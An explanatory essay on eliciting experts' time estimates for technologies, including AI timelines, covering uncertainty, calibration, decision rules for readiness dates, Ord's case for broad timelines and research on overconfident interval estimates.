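# Measuring uncertainty and predictability alongside experts' time estimates

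## What a time estimate leaves out

When measurements cannot settle a question, researchers often use expert elicitation, which means asking people who know the field and recording their answers in a form others can use. For technology, the questions are mostly about timing, such as when a firm will have a working prototype or when an AI system will pass an agreed test. The public tends to hear the answer as a single year. Statisticians, psychologists and economists have studied what else an expert can usefully report, in particular how uncertain the year is and how well anyone could predict it.

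Suppose two experts, A and B, each give the same prototype a 50% chance of existing by 2040. A gives it a 10% chance by 2036 and a 90% chance by 2046, while B gives it a 10% chance by 2030 and a 90% chance by 2075. Reporting only the 2040 estimate would make them appear to agree completely, even though B sees a one in ten chance that the prototype will exist by 2030, which A considers a remote possibility, and a one in ten chance that it still won't exist after 2075. The year they agree on, 2040, is also the one for which each is most uncertain whether the prototype will exist.

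A few terms help distinguish such answers. A *development event* is a stated technical achievement, here the prototype, whose date someone wants to forecast. Two people who mean different things by "working" are forecasting different events. The *time estimate* is a single date or number of years, usually the median of the expert's *date distribution*. That distribution is the probability the expert gives to the event having happened by each date, including the chance that it never happens. A *quantile* is the date by which the expert gives the event a stated probability, so 2036 is A's 10% quantile. A *second-order measure* is anything an interviewer records about a time estimate besides the estimate itself.

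### Three dates and a curve

Surveys can ask about the distribution in two ways. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) randomly split its respondents, who had published at leading AI venues, into two halves. One half estimated how many years it would take before an AI system had a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of managing a task. The other half estimated the probability that an AI system would manage it within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Either way, each person supplies three points on a cumulative curve, with years along the bottom and probability up the side. The curve can never fall, because an event that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2041.

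The analyst chooses the shape of the curve between and beyond the three points. For example, A never gave a figure for 2030. If the interview takes place in 2026 and the analyst draws a straight line from zero in that year to 10% in 2036, A's chance for 2030 is 4%. A bell curve through A's 10% and 50% points puts it below 0.1%. Both curves are consistent with those answers.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found a worse case when he reanalysed that 2023 AI survey. Earlier analysts had fitted each respondent's three points with a gamma distribution, a family of skewed curves with two adjustable parameters, which generally cannot pass through all three points. One respondent thought an event 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When he switched to curves that did pass through every point, the pooled result hardly changed,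 but the gamma fit can still misstate the early or late end of one person's forecast.

### "If" and "when"

The curve need not reach 100%. The firm may give up, or the physics may forbid the thing. Let *c* be the expert's probability that the event ever happens, and G(t) the probability that it has happened by year t, supposing that it happens at all. The date distribution is then

F(t) = c × G(t),

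and it levels off at *c*. So "if" and "when" are separate questions, and an answer to the second alone is ambiguous. "2040" might be the median of F, the year of even odds. It might also be the median of G, the middle of the expert's dates on the assumption of success. With *c* at 60%, the event has only a 30% chance of having happened by the median of G.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that asked separately whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive and when. The Institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists would agree that AGI exists. Assuming that this happens, the experts'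 median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

An expert with those views would give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 50% chance by about 2057 or 2058, if the probability rises linearly between 2050 and 2065. Quoting 2050 as the year of even odds therefore puts it seven or eight years too early. The 20% chance that AGI does not arrive by 2100 includes both later arrival and no arrival at all.

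This expert also could not name a year before 2100 by which the event had a 90% chance of happening. A and B each named a 90% quantile, so each must think the event at least 90% likely to happen eventually. People with more serious doubts have trouble giving such a date. In the 2023 survey, the median respondent expected a 90% chance within 50 years that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but the mean answer was about 457,000 years in Adamczewski's tabulation. A few people evidently typed enormous numbers, and perhaps some of them meant "never".

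### Four meanings of uncertainty

People who call a forecast "uncertain" may have any of four things in mind:

- *Spread* is the width of one expert's date distribution. From the 10% to the 90% quantile, A's is ten years and B's is 45.
- *Disagreement* is the difference between experts' estimates.
- *Confidence*, in the sense that matters here, is how sound the expert thinks the evidence behind the estimate is.
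- *Predictability* is how far evidence that can be had in advance narrows the date of the event. Experts can rate it, or an analyst can measure it from the errors of past forecasts.

Each can change while the others stay the same. Suppose five experts all give A's three dates. If five copies of B replace them, having read the same reports and thinking equally well of them, only the spread of each forecast changes. If the five As instead shift their forecasts so that their medians fall in 2034, 2037, 2040, 2043 and 2046, and each keeps a ten-year spread, only the disagreement between them changes.

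The five As could give the same dates with more or less confidence, depending on their grounds. One panel might work from test records of this prototype, and another from a vague sense that such machines take about fourteen years. Predictability can also differ between events even when the dates, the grounds and the consensus are the same. Suppose one prototype depends on a materials test due in 2028, and a pass would move everybody's estimate to the late 2030s and a failure to the 2040s. Another depends on a series of lucky discoveries that nobody will foresee. The two forecasts are identical in 2026, but only the first will have narrowed by 2029.

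Economists used to treat disagreement among forecasters as a measure of uncertainty. Zarnowitz and Lambros objected in *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction* (1987) that agreement among point predictions is "consensus", while uncertainty is the spread of each forecaster's own probability distribution. They compared the two using American surveys from 1969 to 1981, in which forecasters gave both point predictions and probabilities for output and prices. They found that the standard deviation of the point predictions was generally smaller than the average standard deviation of the individual distributions, particularly at short horizons, so disagreement among forecasters can understate how uncertain the average forecaster is.

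A panel of experts can disagree a great deal. In Adamczewski's analysis, the median AI researcher gives full automation of tasks or occupations a 20% chance of being feasible by 2048, but the middle half of researchers range from 1% to 60%. He recommends publishing that range beside the pooled curve and never reporting only the median year. Disagreement can also shrink without any expert becoming more certain. In a *Delphi survey*, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see the panel's earlier answers in each new round. Their medians may move closer together while each expert's own spread stays as wide as before.

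Confidence is harder to pin down, because the word covers several things itself. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, separate three of them, with intelligence analysis as their main case:

1. The first is the reliability of the available evidence, meaning how little the judgment depends on what the analyst assumed at the start. An analyst who gives a candidate a 50% chance may have a rigorous study that shows an even race, or may know nothing about the race at all. Conversely, the chances of drawing a black card, a diamond or an ace from a shuffled deck are one in two, one in four and one in thirteen, and all three rest on equally good grounds.
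2. The second is the range of reasonable opinion. Climate scientists work from detailed simulations, and different models still give substantially different answers, so good evidence can leave a wide range.
3. The third is *responsiveness*, how much a forecast is expected to move when new information arrives.

The hunt for Osama bin Laden shows why the third should be treated separately. President Obama's advisers put the chance that he was in a compound in Abbottabad at anywhere from 30 or 40% to 95%, and the president found the discussion confusing. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that such a range can always be condensed into a single probability. If so, the range adds nothing to the estimate, and a statement of confidence is most useful for telling the listener how far the estimate might shift.

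In autumn 2010 more intelligence could still be gathered, and Obama asked for it. By spring 2011 no feasible methods of gathering more remained, and delay was getting riskier. In Friedman and Zeckhauser's reading, responsiveness was the only major element of the uncertainty that had changed, and that change determined Obama's decision.

Some experts don't say how uncertain their time estimates are because putting a number on the uncertainty looks falsely precise. But Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* argues that decision makers who aren't told how strong the evidence is have to guess.

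### The coin under the cup

Uncertainty can be *epistemic*, which means it comes from missing knowledge, or *aleatory*, which means it comes from chance in the process itself. When a coin has been tossed and covered with a cup, the uncertainty is epistemic, because the result is already fixed and anyone can learn it by lifting the cup. Before the toss, the chance of heads is also one half, but the uncertainty is aleatory because there is no result to discover yet. The Abbottabad raid involved both kinds. Bin Laden either was or was not in the compound, while a mechanical failure on the night was still a matter of chance.

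People seem to feel the difference from an early age. *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty* (Fox and Ulkumen, 2011) describes an experiment in which children aged four to six had to place trays under two coloured doors to be ready for an orange or a green block. Most put a tray under each door when the block had not yet been drawn, but under only one door when it had been drawn and hidden. Adults, similarly, would rather guess the result of a die roll before the roll than after it, though the odds are the same.

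A research programme involves both epistemic and aleatory uncertainty. Suppose a laboratory wants a battery cell that survives 5,000 charging cycles. The chosen electrolyte's chemistry already determines whether it breaks down at the working voltage, but nobody knows the answer, so this uncertainty is epistemic. Whether a furnace fails in a critical month, or which of several hundred mixtures the team happens to try first, is closer to aleatory, because it has yet to be determined. The distinction depends partly on what the observer knows. Fox and Ulkumen count anything people cannot predict for practical purposes as aleatory, and a maintenance engineer who knows the furnace might well predict its failure.

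An event is predictable to the degree that research can reduce the uncertainty about it early enough to help forecast it. Research can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatory uncertainty, and some epistemic uncertainty lasts until the event itself. This would happen if the only way to test the electrolyte were to cycle finished cells for years. B's 45 years might therefore reflect facts that B could look up next month, facts that only the finished project will reveal, or chance. The three dates are the same in each case, so the interviewer has to ask which applies.

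### Calibrated, and still little help

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often events occur. A's 80% interval runs from 2036 to 2046 and B's from 2030 to 2075, each with a 10% chance that the prototype appears earlier and a 10% chance that it appears later. A calibrated expert's 80% intervals contain the true value 80% of the time. One prototype isn't enough to test calibration, since a date such as 2043 would fall within both intervals. The test requires many forecasts from each expert, and A and B could both pass it.

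Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, use simulated weather to show that two forecasters can both be well calibrated while one gives narrower intervals. In each round, the computer draws a number μ, the state of the atmosphere, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. It then draws the weather from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An "ideal" forecaster sees μ and forecasts that second distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and always forecasts the long-run distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 2. Over 10,000 rounds, the ideal forecaster's 90% intervals contained the outcome 90.0% of the time and were 3.29 wide, while the climatological forecaster's contained it 90.7% of the time and were 4.65 wide. Gneiting and colleagues call the concentration of a forecast distribution *sharpness*,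 and they recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

Predictability can also be measured in this set-up. The weather has a total variance of 2, and knowing μ removes 1, so advance evidence accounts for half of the variance and chance for the rest, whoever is forecasting. Responsiveness differs between the two forecasters, because the climatological forecaster would have to change their forecast on learning μ, which the ideal forecaster has already used.

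A wide, calibrated interval can come from using information badly as well as from not having it. Another of Gneiting and colleagues' simulated forecasters is also given μ, but widens its forecast by mixing in a copy shifted up or down at random. Its 90% intervals are 3.68 wide and contain the outcome 90.1% of the time. The claim in *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) that calibrated forecasts of different sharpness differ purely in the information behind them therefore looks slightly too strong.

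B's 45-year range may only reflect how long prototypes of this type have taken in the past. If so, B is honest and, over many prototypes, right as often as promised. But a planner who must decide in 2032 whether to build a factory learns only that the prototype may already exist or may be more than forty years away. A's narrow range is more useful if it is calibrated, and possibly even if it is not, because a sharp but biased forecast can have a smaller mean-square error than a climatological one, which uses only past frequencies. If prototypes usually arrive two years later than A predicts, the planner can add two years to A's dates, but shifting B's range would leave it too wide to be useful.

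## Why decisions need more than a single date

Suppose the planner has to choose *r*, the year a factory will be ready for the prototype. Each year the factory is late costs the firm *L* in lost sales, and each year it is early costs *E* for an idle building. A planner who knows only that A and B both say 2040 can't choose *r* sensibly, except in one special case.

### Choosing when to be ready

Imagine putting *r* off a little. With probability F(r) the prototype already exists by then, and further delay costs L a year. With probability 1 − F(r) it doesn't exist yet, and further delay saves E a year. So each year of delay changes the expected cost by

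L × F(r) − E × (1 − F(r)).

For early dates F(r) is close to zero, so the result is negative and putting the factory off saves money. Delay stops paying when the two terms are equal, which happens when

F(r) = E / (E + L).

If L is nine times E, the right-hand side is one tenth, and the best readiness date is the 10% quantile. That is 2036 for a planner who trusts A and 2030 for one who trusts B. If an idle factory costs nine times as much as lost sales, the best date is instead the 90% quantile, which is 2046 for A and 2075 for B. If L = E, the best date is the median, which is 2040 for both experts.

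Using the median anyway can be expensive. Suppose E is $1 million, L is $9 million, and F rises in a straight line between each expert's 10% and 50% points. F then averages 30% over that period, so each year of delay costs an average of 0.3 × 9 − 0.7 × 1 = $2 million. Opening in 2040 instead of 2036 therefore costs $8 million on A's forecast, and opening in 2040 instead of 2030 costs $20 million on B's.

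The rule also covers events that may never happen, because F includes that possibility. If someone gives the prototype a 40% chance of ever existing, their curve never reaches 50%, so with equal costs they should not build the factory at all.

Real costs are rarely so regular. If the first firm to market takes every customer, being a month late is as bad as being five years late. The planner should then compare the cost of another idle year with that loss multiplied by the chance that the prototype arrives in the coming year, given that it hasn't arrived already. Estimating that chance still requires the shape of the curve, which a median doesn't give.

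When acting too late would do great harm, even a small probability can justify action. Issues in Science and Technology describes a survey of experts in October 2005, before a meeting about avian flu. Most of the public health experts put the chance that the H5N1 virus would start passing efficiently between people within three years at around 10%. With an expected death rate of 15% among those infected, that was reason enough for concern. The technology experts at the meeting gave higher probabilities, perhaps because they took the health experts' worry as a sign that a pandemic was likely. An expert who gives an early date because lateness would be terrible can likewise lead people to mistake concern for a high probability. It is safer for the expert to supply F and for the planner to judge how bad each outcome would be.

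### When a single probability is enough

The readiness rule requires only F from the expert. The result doesn't depend on how many studies support the curve or whether colleagues agree with it. A sceptic could accept the rule and still see no use for statements of confidence.

In *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, Friedman and Zeckhauser partly share this view. They imagine two urns of 100 marbles, one with 40 red marbles and the other with 80. A player who can't tell the urns apart draws a marble from one of them and wins a prize if it is red. The player's chance of winning is 60%, and acting on a lower figure gives the first urn extra weight for no reason. If the player thinks the second urn is twice as likely as the first, the chance is 67%. The same arithmetic applies to the estimates President Obama heard from his advisers. Four of the estimates were 40, 60, 80 and 95%,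 which average 69% if all four deserve equal weight, though Obama concluded that the odds were about even.

Most people prefer known odds, as the economist Daniel Ellsberg pointed out. They will pay extra to draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black marbles instead of one with an unknown mix, whichever colour wins. Friedman and Zeckhauser call this a fallacy, because it implies that red and black each have less than an even chance in the unknown urn. They also reject adjusting a probability to be on the safe side, because the adjustment depends on what the listener wants to avoid. Caution would lower the probability given for a hoped-for success and raise it for a feared attack.

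I think the argument is right for a choice that someone has to make immediately and can't revise. But it condenses several probabilities of the same event into one, rather than several possible dates into one date.

Friedman and Zeckhauser likewise say that an analyst may average estimates of one outcome's probability but should not reduce a range of possible outcomes, such as the number of nuclear weapons a state might have, to a single value. A planner who trusts A and B equally can average their probabilities for 2036, which are 10% and about 34% on the straight-line curve, and use 22%. Replacing B's range with 2040 would discard the quantile the planner needs.

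So the objection applies only to putting a further range around each probability, not to giving a spread of dates. Friedman and Zeckhauser concede an exception even there, in a footnote. "Between 0 and 100%" and "50%" are equivalent for someone who must act now. But if the decision can wait, the first may be a reason to find out more, while the second may come from a careful weighing of evidence that is unlikely to shift.

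### What waiting can buy

The prototype depends on a materials test due in 2028. Nobody knows yet what probability the expert will give, after the test, that the prototype will exist by 2040. But the average of that probability over the possible results, weighted by their likelihood, must equal the expert's probability today. Friedman and Zeckhauser compare this to a share price, because investors who expect a price to rise buy until it has risen. In the same way, an expert who expects to be more optimistic next year should be more optimistic today. Asking experts how their estimates might change is therefore also a way to check whether their current views are consistent.

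The variance of a yes-or-no event with probability *p* is p(1 − p), which is also the expected squared error of the forecast. It splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = E[q(1 − q)] + Var(q).

Here E[ ] means the average over possible test results and is unrelated to the cost E. The first part is the uncertainty that remains after the test, and the second is the uncertainty the test removes. They sum to p(1 − p) because E[q(1 − q)] equals E[q] − E[q²]. Since E[q] is *p* and E[q²] is Var(q) + p², the difference is p(1 − p) − Var(q).

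Suppose *p* is 0.5, and the test will move it to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal odds. The variance is 0.25 today and will be 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 after either result, so the test removes 0.09, or 36% of the variance. If the prototype depended on lucky discoveries instead, *q* might still be 0.5 in 2028, and waiting would have brought no benefit.

Friedman and Zeckhauser describe three hypothetical briefings about Abbottabad, each starting from a 70% chance that bin Laden is there. The last column of the table shows the results of applying the formula to their numbers.

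| Prospect for the next month | Possible later estimates | Variance removed |
|---|---|---|
| No new information | 60%, 70% or 80%, equally likely | 3% |
| Small shifts | 80% (three chances in four), 50% (one in five) or 0% (one in twenty) | 19% |
| Possibly decisive information | 70% (one chance in two), 100% (35 in 100) or 0% (15 in 100) | 50% |

A president with only the figure of 70% could not tell these apart, although the case for waiting is much stronger in the third.

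The value of waiting depends on the decision as well as the variance. Suppose the factory costs $60 million and brings in $100 million if the prototype exists by 2040, and nothing otherwise. Committing today loses $10 million on average, so the planner would decline. After a pass, the factory has an expected profit of $20 million, and after a failure the planner can still decline. Waiting for the test is therefore worth $10 million on average, minus the cost of the delay. If the factory cost $85 million, the planner would decline even after a pass. The test would still remove 36% of the variance, but it would be worth nothing because neither result would change the decision.

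Some choices can be revised partway, which gives the planner a third option. Suppose design and permits account for $5 million of the $60 million, and the planner can spend that now and the rest only after a pass. The expected profit is half of $25 million, minus the $5 million, or $7.5 million. Spending in stages beats waiting if a delay would cost more than $2.5 million.

The spread of an estimate also affects whether new information arrives in time to use. Suppose the factory takes four years to build and being late costs nine times as much as being early. A planner who trusts A wants it ready in 2036 and need not start until 2032, so they can wait for the 2028 test result without delaying the factory. A planner who trusts B wants it ready in 2030 and has to start in 2026, two years before the test.

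### Three kinds of confidence and their uses

Friedman and Zeckhauser divide confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion and responsiveness. These correspond to stages of Bayesian reasoning, in which a person starts with a belief and revises it as evidence comes in. In principle, an analyst could measure reliability by starting again with every hypothesis equally credible and seeing how far the answer moves. Var(q) is one way to measure responsiveness.

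In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that reliability has no direct effect on a choice by expected utility, which weighs each outcome's value by its probability, but they think it affects whether someone can justify the choice to others. Courts, for example, require evidence about the particular defendant, however likely guilt may seem. In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told President George W. Bush that a site in Syria called al-Kibar was surely part of a weapons programme. But Hayden could not find the other parts, so he gave the judgment only low confidence. By Hayden's account, Bush replied that his policy required an imminent threat and that he would not strike.

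The same concern applies when a government wants to restrict a product or spend public money because of a technology forecast. A firm risking its own money has less need to prove its case to outsiders.

The range of opinion is most useful when it leads someone to ask why people differ. When Obama asked about the gap between 95% and 60%, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Morell, explained that the counterterrorism officials trusted their methods after recent successes, while his own experience with the mistaken intelligence on Iraqi weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. A planner could likewise ask B why 2030 seems possible. B may know of a supplier that A has never heard of, or may mean something less demanding by "working".

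Responsiveness, or how much an estimate might change with further study, helps a leader decide whether to act now or wait. An expert can't state it without knowing how much time and money will go into that study. It can be low even when the evidence is thin and reasonable people disagree, as in Friedman and Zeckhauser's example of the chance of war between the United States and China by 2030. More study of that question would probably change few minds in time to matter. A leader who heard only "low confidence" might wait for information that is unlikely to arrive in time.

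At al-Kibar, by contrast, the analysts had better evidence and agreed more than they had at Abbottabad, but the reactor was years from producing weapons-grade material and they could still learn more. Bush had little to lose by waiting, and he waited. Friedman and Zeckhauser use this case to illustrate both reliability and responsiveness, so we can't tell from it which one led him to wait, but it shows why a single label of "low", "medium" or "high" isn't enough. National security professionals also responded to all three parts in a survey experiment.

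### Ord's case for broad timelines

In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI. He argues that most people should hold a wide distribution over when "transformative AI" will arrive, rather than short or long timelines. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its aims conflicted with ours, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

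Ord gives two reasons against a narrow forecast. First, well-informed people disagree, and someone with a narrow forecast has to assume that most of those who disagree are wrong. Second, many of these people have wide distributions themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, has a reputation for short timelines. He thinks 2028 is the most likely year for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gives only a 27% chance of its arriving by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to a hundred years away.

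The two men's medians are eight years apart, but their 10% quantiles are about 2027 and 2029. Under the readiness rule, if being late is nine times as bad as being early, they should want to be ready at nearly the same time. The comparison is rough because they are forecasting somewhat different things.

Ord first argues that each expert's forecast should be wide enough to reflect the disagreement between experts. This follows the logic of the urns and is sound for someone who can't tell which experts are better. The argument is weaker for someone with good grounds to trust one expert over another, and a wide distribution has no merit in itself. Ord answers that the relevant evidence comes from so many fields that no individual is well placed to judge it all.

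Ord warns planners against choosing whichever credible date is most convenient. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't. Ord also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to clear, because he thinks that is very unlikely to happen until the events are upon us. In the terms used above, he expects *q* to stay near *p* until it is too late to act.

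He gives little evidence for that, and some of his material suggests the opposite. He cites a graph of forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus, where the average time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about five within five years. The forecasts were highly responsive to something, but nobody can know whether they became more accurate until AGI arrives.

Ord recommends that governments hedge against early arrival, but he also defends slow projects. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. If the AI's arrival would make the book useless, the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. On Kokotajlo's distribution, a five-year project keeps less than half, so it would have to be more than twice as good as a quick one to be worth choosing. Ord guesses that a person whose best option takes five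 to ten years to pay off should stick with it about half the time. He gives the example of Giving What We Can, which he co-founded in 2009 to encourage donations to effective charities and which more than 10,000 people have since joined.

He adds that a plan for 2035 should depend less on today's circumstances. By then the leading companies and the public mood may have changed, and people who warned of an earlier date may have lost credibility.

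One reader replied that most people should still concentrate on short timelines, mainly because effort does the most good there. The reader gave a 25% chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. They argued that if AI comes soon, the danger is greater, and the world will look more like today's, which makes it easier to plan for. They added that work done for an early date would remain useful if AI came late.

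Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, argues that planners should multiply the probability of each timeline by its "leverage", the good that a given strategy would do if that timeline came true. It accepts that short timelines are more neglected and carry more risk of an AI takeover, but argues that the usual case for their higher leverage leaves out major considerations on the other side. Ord's figures for Kokotajlo give a 28% chance of arrival during the current American presidential term. If effort aimed at that term did three times as much good as effort aimed at later ones, the current term would carry 54% of the weight. A dispute over leverage can therefore matter as much as one over dates. In Wiblin's summary of a later interview, Ord agrees that work on short timelines has special advantages but still wants a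 balanced portfolio.

Another reader complained that nobody will be able to say when AI "could take over", so the forecast will become less useful as the moment approaches. Ord answered that even with a precise milestone, such as AI that can replace 99% of fully remote jobs, the forecaster has to guess how the milestone relates to the danger, and may spend most of their effort on how hard the last 1% of jobs will be to automate.

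A third reader asked how to explain a distribution to friends who don't think in statistics. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. Even these two dates are more useful than a median to anyone choosing when to be ready.

### Forecasts as scenarios

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, put less weight on the probabilities. Their report for RAND, an American policy research organisation, advises officials to use AI forecasts to structure scenarios, not as point estimates to optimise around. (Language models did the primary drafting, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it.) The report recommends preparing for AI futures that are plausible, consequential and demanding, including some in which AGI comes soon, just as defence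 planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

This is sensible when experts can't agree on a curve, but an agency still needs probabilities to decide how much to spend on each plausible scenario. The readiness rule at least requires little precision. If an agency's costs make the 10% quantile the relevant date, it needs only a rough estimate of that date and can ignore arguments about the median.

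Sarma and colleagues also give both sides of the argument for preparing early because being late could do more harm. If AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, the harm could be severe, while preparing too soon may only mean that a government has paid early for testing facilities and trained staff. But premature regulation can hold back useful products and protect large firms from small ones, and those losses are hard to see. Taken to extremes, the argument can justify almost any precaution, because as L grows relative to E, the threshold in the formula approaches zero and the readiness date approaches the present. Anyone who uses this argument should therefore estimate both E and L.

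They propose handling timelines differently for each kind of policy. Security policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. Support for research should continue whatever the timeline. Help for displaced workers can respond to job losses as they appear, though the authors note that the necessary programmes take years of legislation and administration to set up. That qualification fits poorly with their remark that the difference between 2027 and 2030 has limited operational consequence, since three years matter a good deal to an agency that needs four years to prepare.

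Sarma and colleagues are more hopeful than Ord about learning in advance. They propose triggers for reassessment, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, or automating more than half of AI research. They don't want these triggers to set off fixed responses, because AI has already passed thresholds that once seemed remarkable without any dramatic change in policy. A trigger is useful to the extent that reaching it would change the forecast while there is still time to act. Before adopting one, an agency could ask its experts for two date distributions, one assuming AI passes the threshold by 2028 and one assuming it doesn't. If the two were nearly the same, the agency would need a different indicator.

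They also point out that knowing an event has a 20% chance is little help in judging whether a particular action would change that chance. The readiness rule has the same limitation, since it treats F as fixed. That is reasonable for a factory owner waiting for someone else's prototype. But a government that can fund or restrict the research needs a separate curve for each policy it is considering.

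## Experiments on how to ask for uncertainty

A planner who aims for 2036 because A gives the prototype a 10% chance by then is relying on A's 10% forecasts to come true about one time in ten. Psychologists have tested such statements for decades, mostly by asking people for ranges and counting how many contain the true value. The share that do is the *hit rate*. When people say they are 80% or 90% sure of their ranges, the hit rate is usually far lower.

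### Ranges that are too narrow

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, call this excessive certainty *overprecision*. In a typical experiment, participants estimate the length of the Nile and give a range that they are 90% sure contains it. Fewer than half of such ranges contain the correct answer.

*Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (Soll and Klayman, 2004) reports experiments in which people's 80% ranges contained the right answer as little as 39% of the time. Some people's ranges were only 40% as wide as they should have been, given how accurate their information was. These two figures are consistent, because if errors follow a bell curve, an 80% range at 40% of its proper width contains the right answer 39% of the time. If A were that overconfident, a range of the proper width would run from 2030 to 2055 instead of 2036 to 2046. A's early date would then be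 the same as B's, and a planner who had trusted A would be aiming six years too late.

A hit rate can be low even when the ranges are wide enough on average. Suppose someone makes half of their 80% ranges half as wide as they should be, and the other half one and a half times as wide. The average width is right, but the narrow ranges lose more hits than the wide ones gain, so the hit rate drops to 71%. Soll and Klayman found that erratic widths can cause some of the overconfidence, but the main cause is that ranges are consistently too narrow.

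Knowing the subject doesn't reliably make people's ranges better calibrated. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in a paper also called *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked IT professionals and students at a Californian university about both the IT industry and the university. The experts' ranges had midpoints closer to the truth, which raised their hit rate, but were also narrower, which lowered it. The two effects cancelled out, so experts and novices were about equally overconfident.

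Experts did better than the public in a test on real forecasts, though not well. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* describes a survey from April 2020 in which 140 British experts, including epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 laypeople predicted four quantities for the end of that year. They were asked for ranges with a 75% chance of containing the outcome. On average, fewer than half of the outcomes fell within the experts' ranges, and laypeople were more overconfident, even those who scored well on a numeracy test. All four questions were about the same pandemic, so misjudging its severity could make several ranges miss the outcome.

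*Eliciting Expert Opinion in Acquisition Cost and Schedule Estimating* (Brown, 2019) pooled five studies in which business and engineering experts gave ranges for questions in their own fields. Brown, who teaches cost analysis for the US Air Force, wanted to test a handbook rule that an expert's range covers about 70% of the possibilities. The rule came from a survey of 1,000 petroleum engineers, but they had answered general-knowledge questions, such as how large Canada is.

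The five studies contain 17 surveys and about 21,000 predictions. The hit rate was below the stated confidence in every survey and never above 70%, even when the question asked for a range that was 100% certain. On average, 50% ranges had a hit rate of 21%, 80% ranges 33% and 90% ranges 45%. The figure for 80% ranges comes entirely from chief financial officers' forecasts of the American stock market over the following year. These 11,600 forecasts came from only nine years of surveys, so a single surprising year could make many of them wrong at once.

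### Separate questions for early and late dates

An interviewer can ask A for a single range that is 80% likely to contain the date. Or the interviewer can ask first for the date by which A sees a 10% chance that the prototype will exist, and then for the date by which A sees a 90% chance. Both methods ask for the same two dates, but when Soll and Klayman tried them, the hit rate was 39% for single ranges and 57% for separate questions.

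They suggest that people search their memory again for each question and so find more evidence. When asked for an early date, A might remember a supplier that delivered ahead of schedule, and when asked for a late date, a laboratory that lost its funding. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) compares this to "considering the opposite", a technique in which people look for reasons their first answer might be wrong.

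Interviewers usually want a middle value as well. Brown recommends asking for it last, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it when they choose the ends of the range. In Brown's procedure, the expert also explains what would have to happen for each extreme to come true. The interviewer can then ask the expert to imagine that the truth lies beyond the upper end and to explain why. The experiments Brown cites for these recommendations used non-experts.

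### Letting experts choose their confidence

In the four-step question, the expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, and then says how likely the range is to contain the truth. The expert doesn't have to fit the range to a percentage someone else chose. A might say, for instance, "2034 to 2050, most likely 2040, and I'm 65% sure".

To compare that answer with other people's 80% ranges, the analyst has to widen it. On a bell curve, an 80% range is 1.37 times as wide as a 65% range, so A's would run from about 2032 to 2054. The widened range depends on the curve the analyst assumes as well as on A's judgment.

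*Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) tested the method with 79 specialists in three studies. Two groups of 21 and 24 epidemiologists and public health experts estimated rates of infectious disease, and 34 ecologists and biologists estimated populations of marine invertebrates. Over the three studies, 80% ranges contained the truth 68.1% of the time, a shortfall of 11.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 20.3).

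The table compares this result with Soll and Klayman's. The last column converts each hit rate into a width, assuming errors follow a bell curve.

| Question format | Hit rate of 80% ranges | Width, as a share of the proper width |
|---|---|---|
| Single range (Soll and Klayman) | 39% | 40% |
| Separate low and high questions (Soll and Klayman) | 57% | 62% |
| Studies of the four-step question (Speirs-Bridge and colleagues) | 68% | 78% |

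We can't credit all of the improvement in the last row to the question format, because different people answered different questions. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues compared four-step and three-point questions directly in two of their studies. The four-step version reduced overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 1.18, so the benefit could be large or almost nothing.

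### Spreading the probability over every date

In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) proposed dividing all the possible answers into bins and asking for the probability of each, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. The expert then has to give very late dates a probability, even if it is zero, whereas an expert asked only for a range can forget about them.

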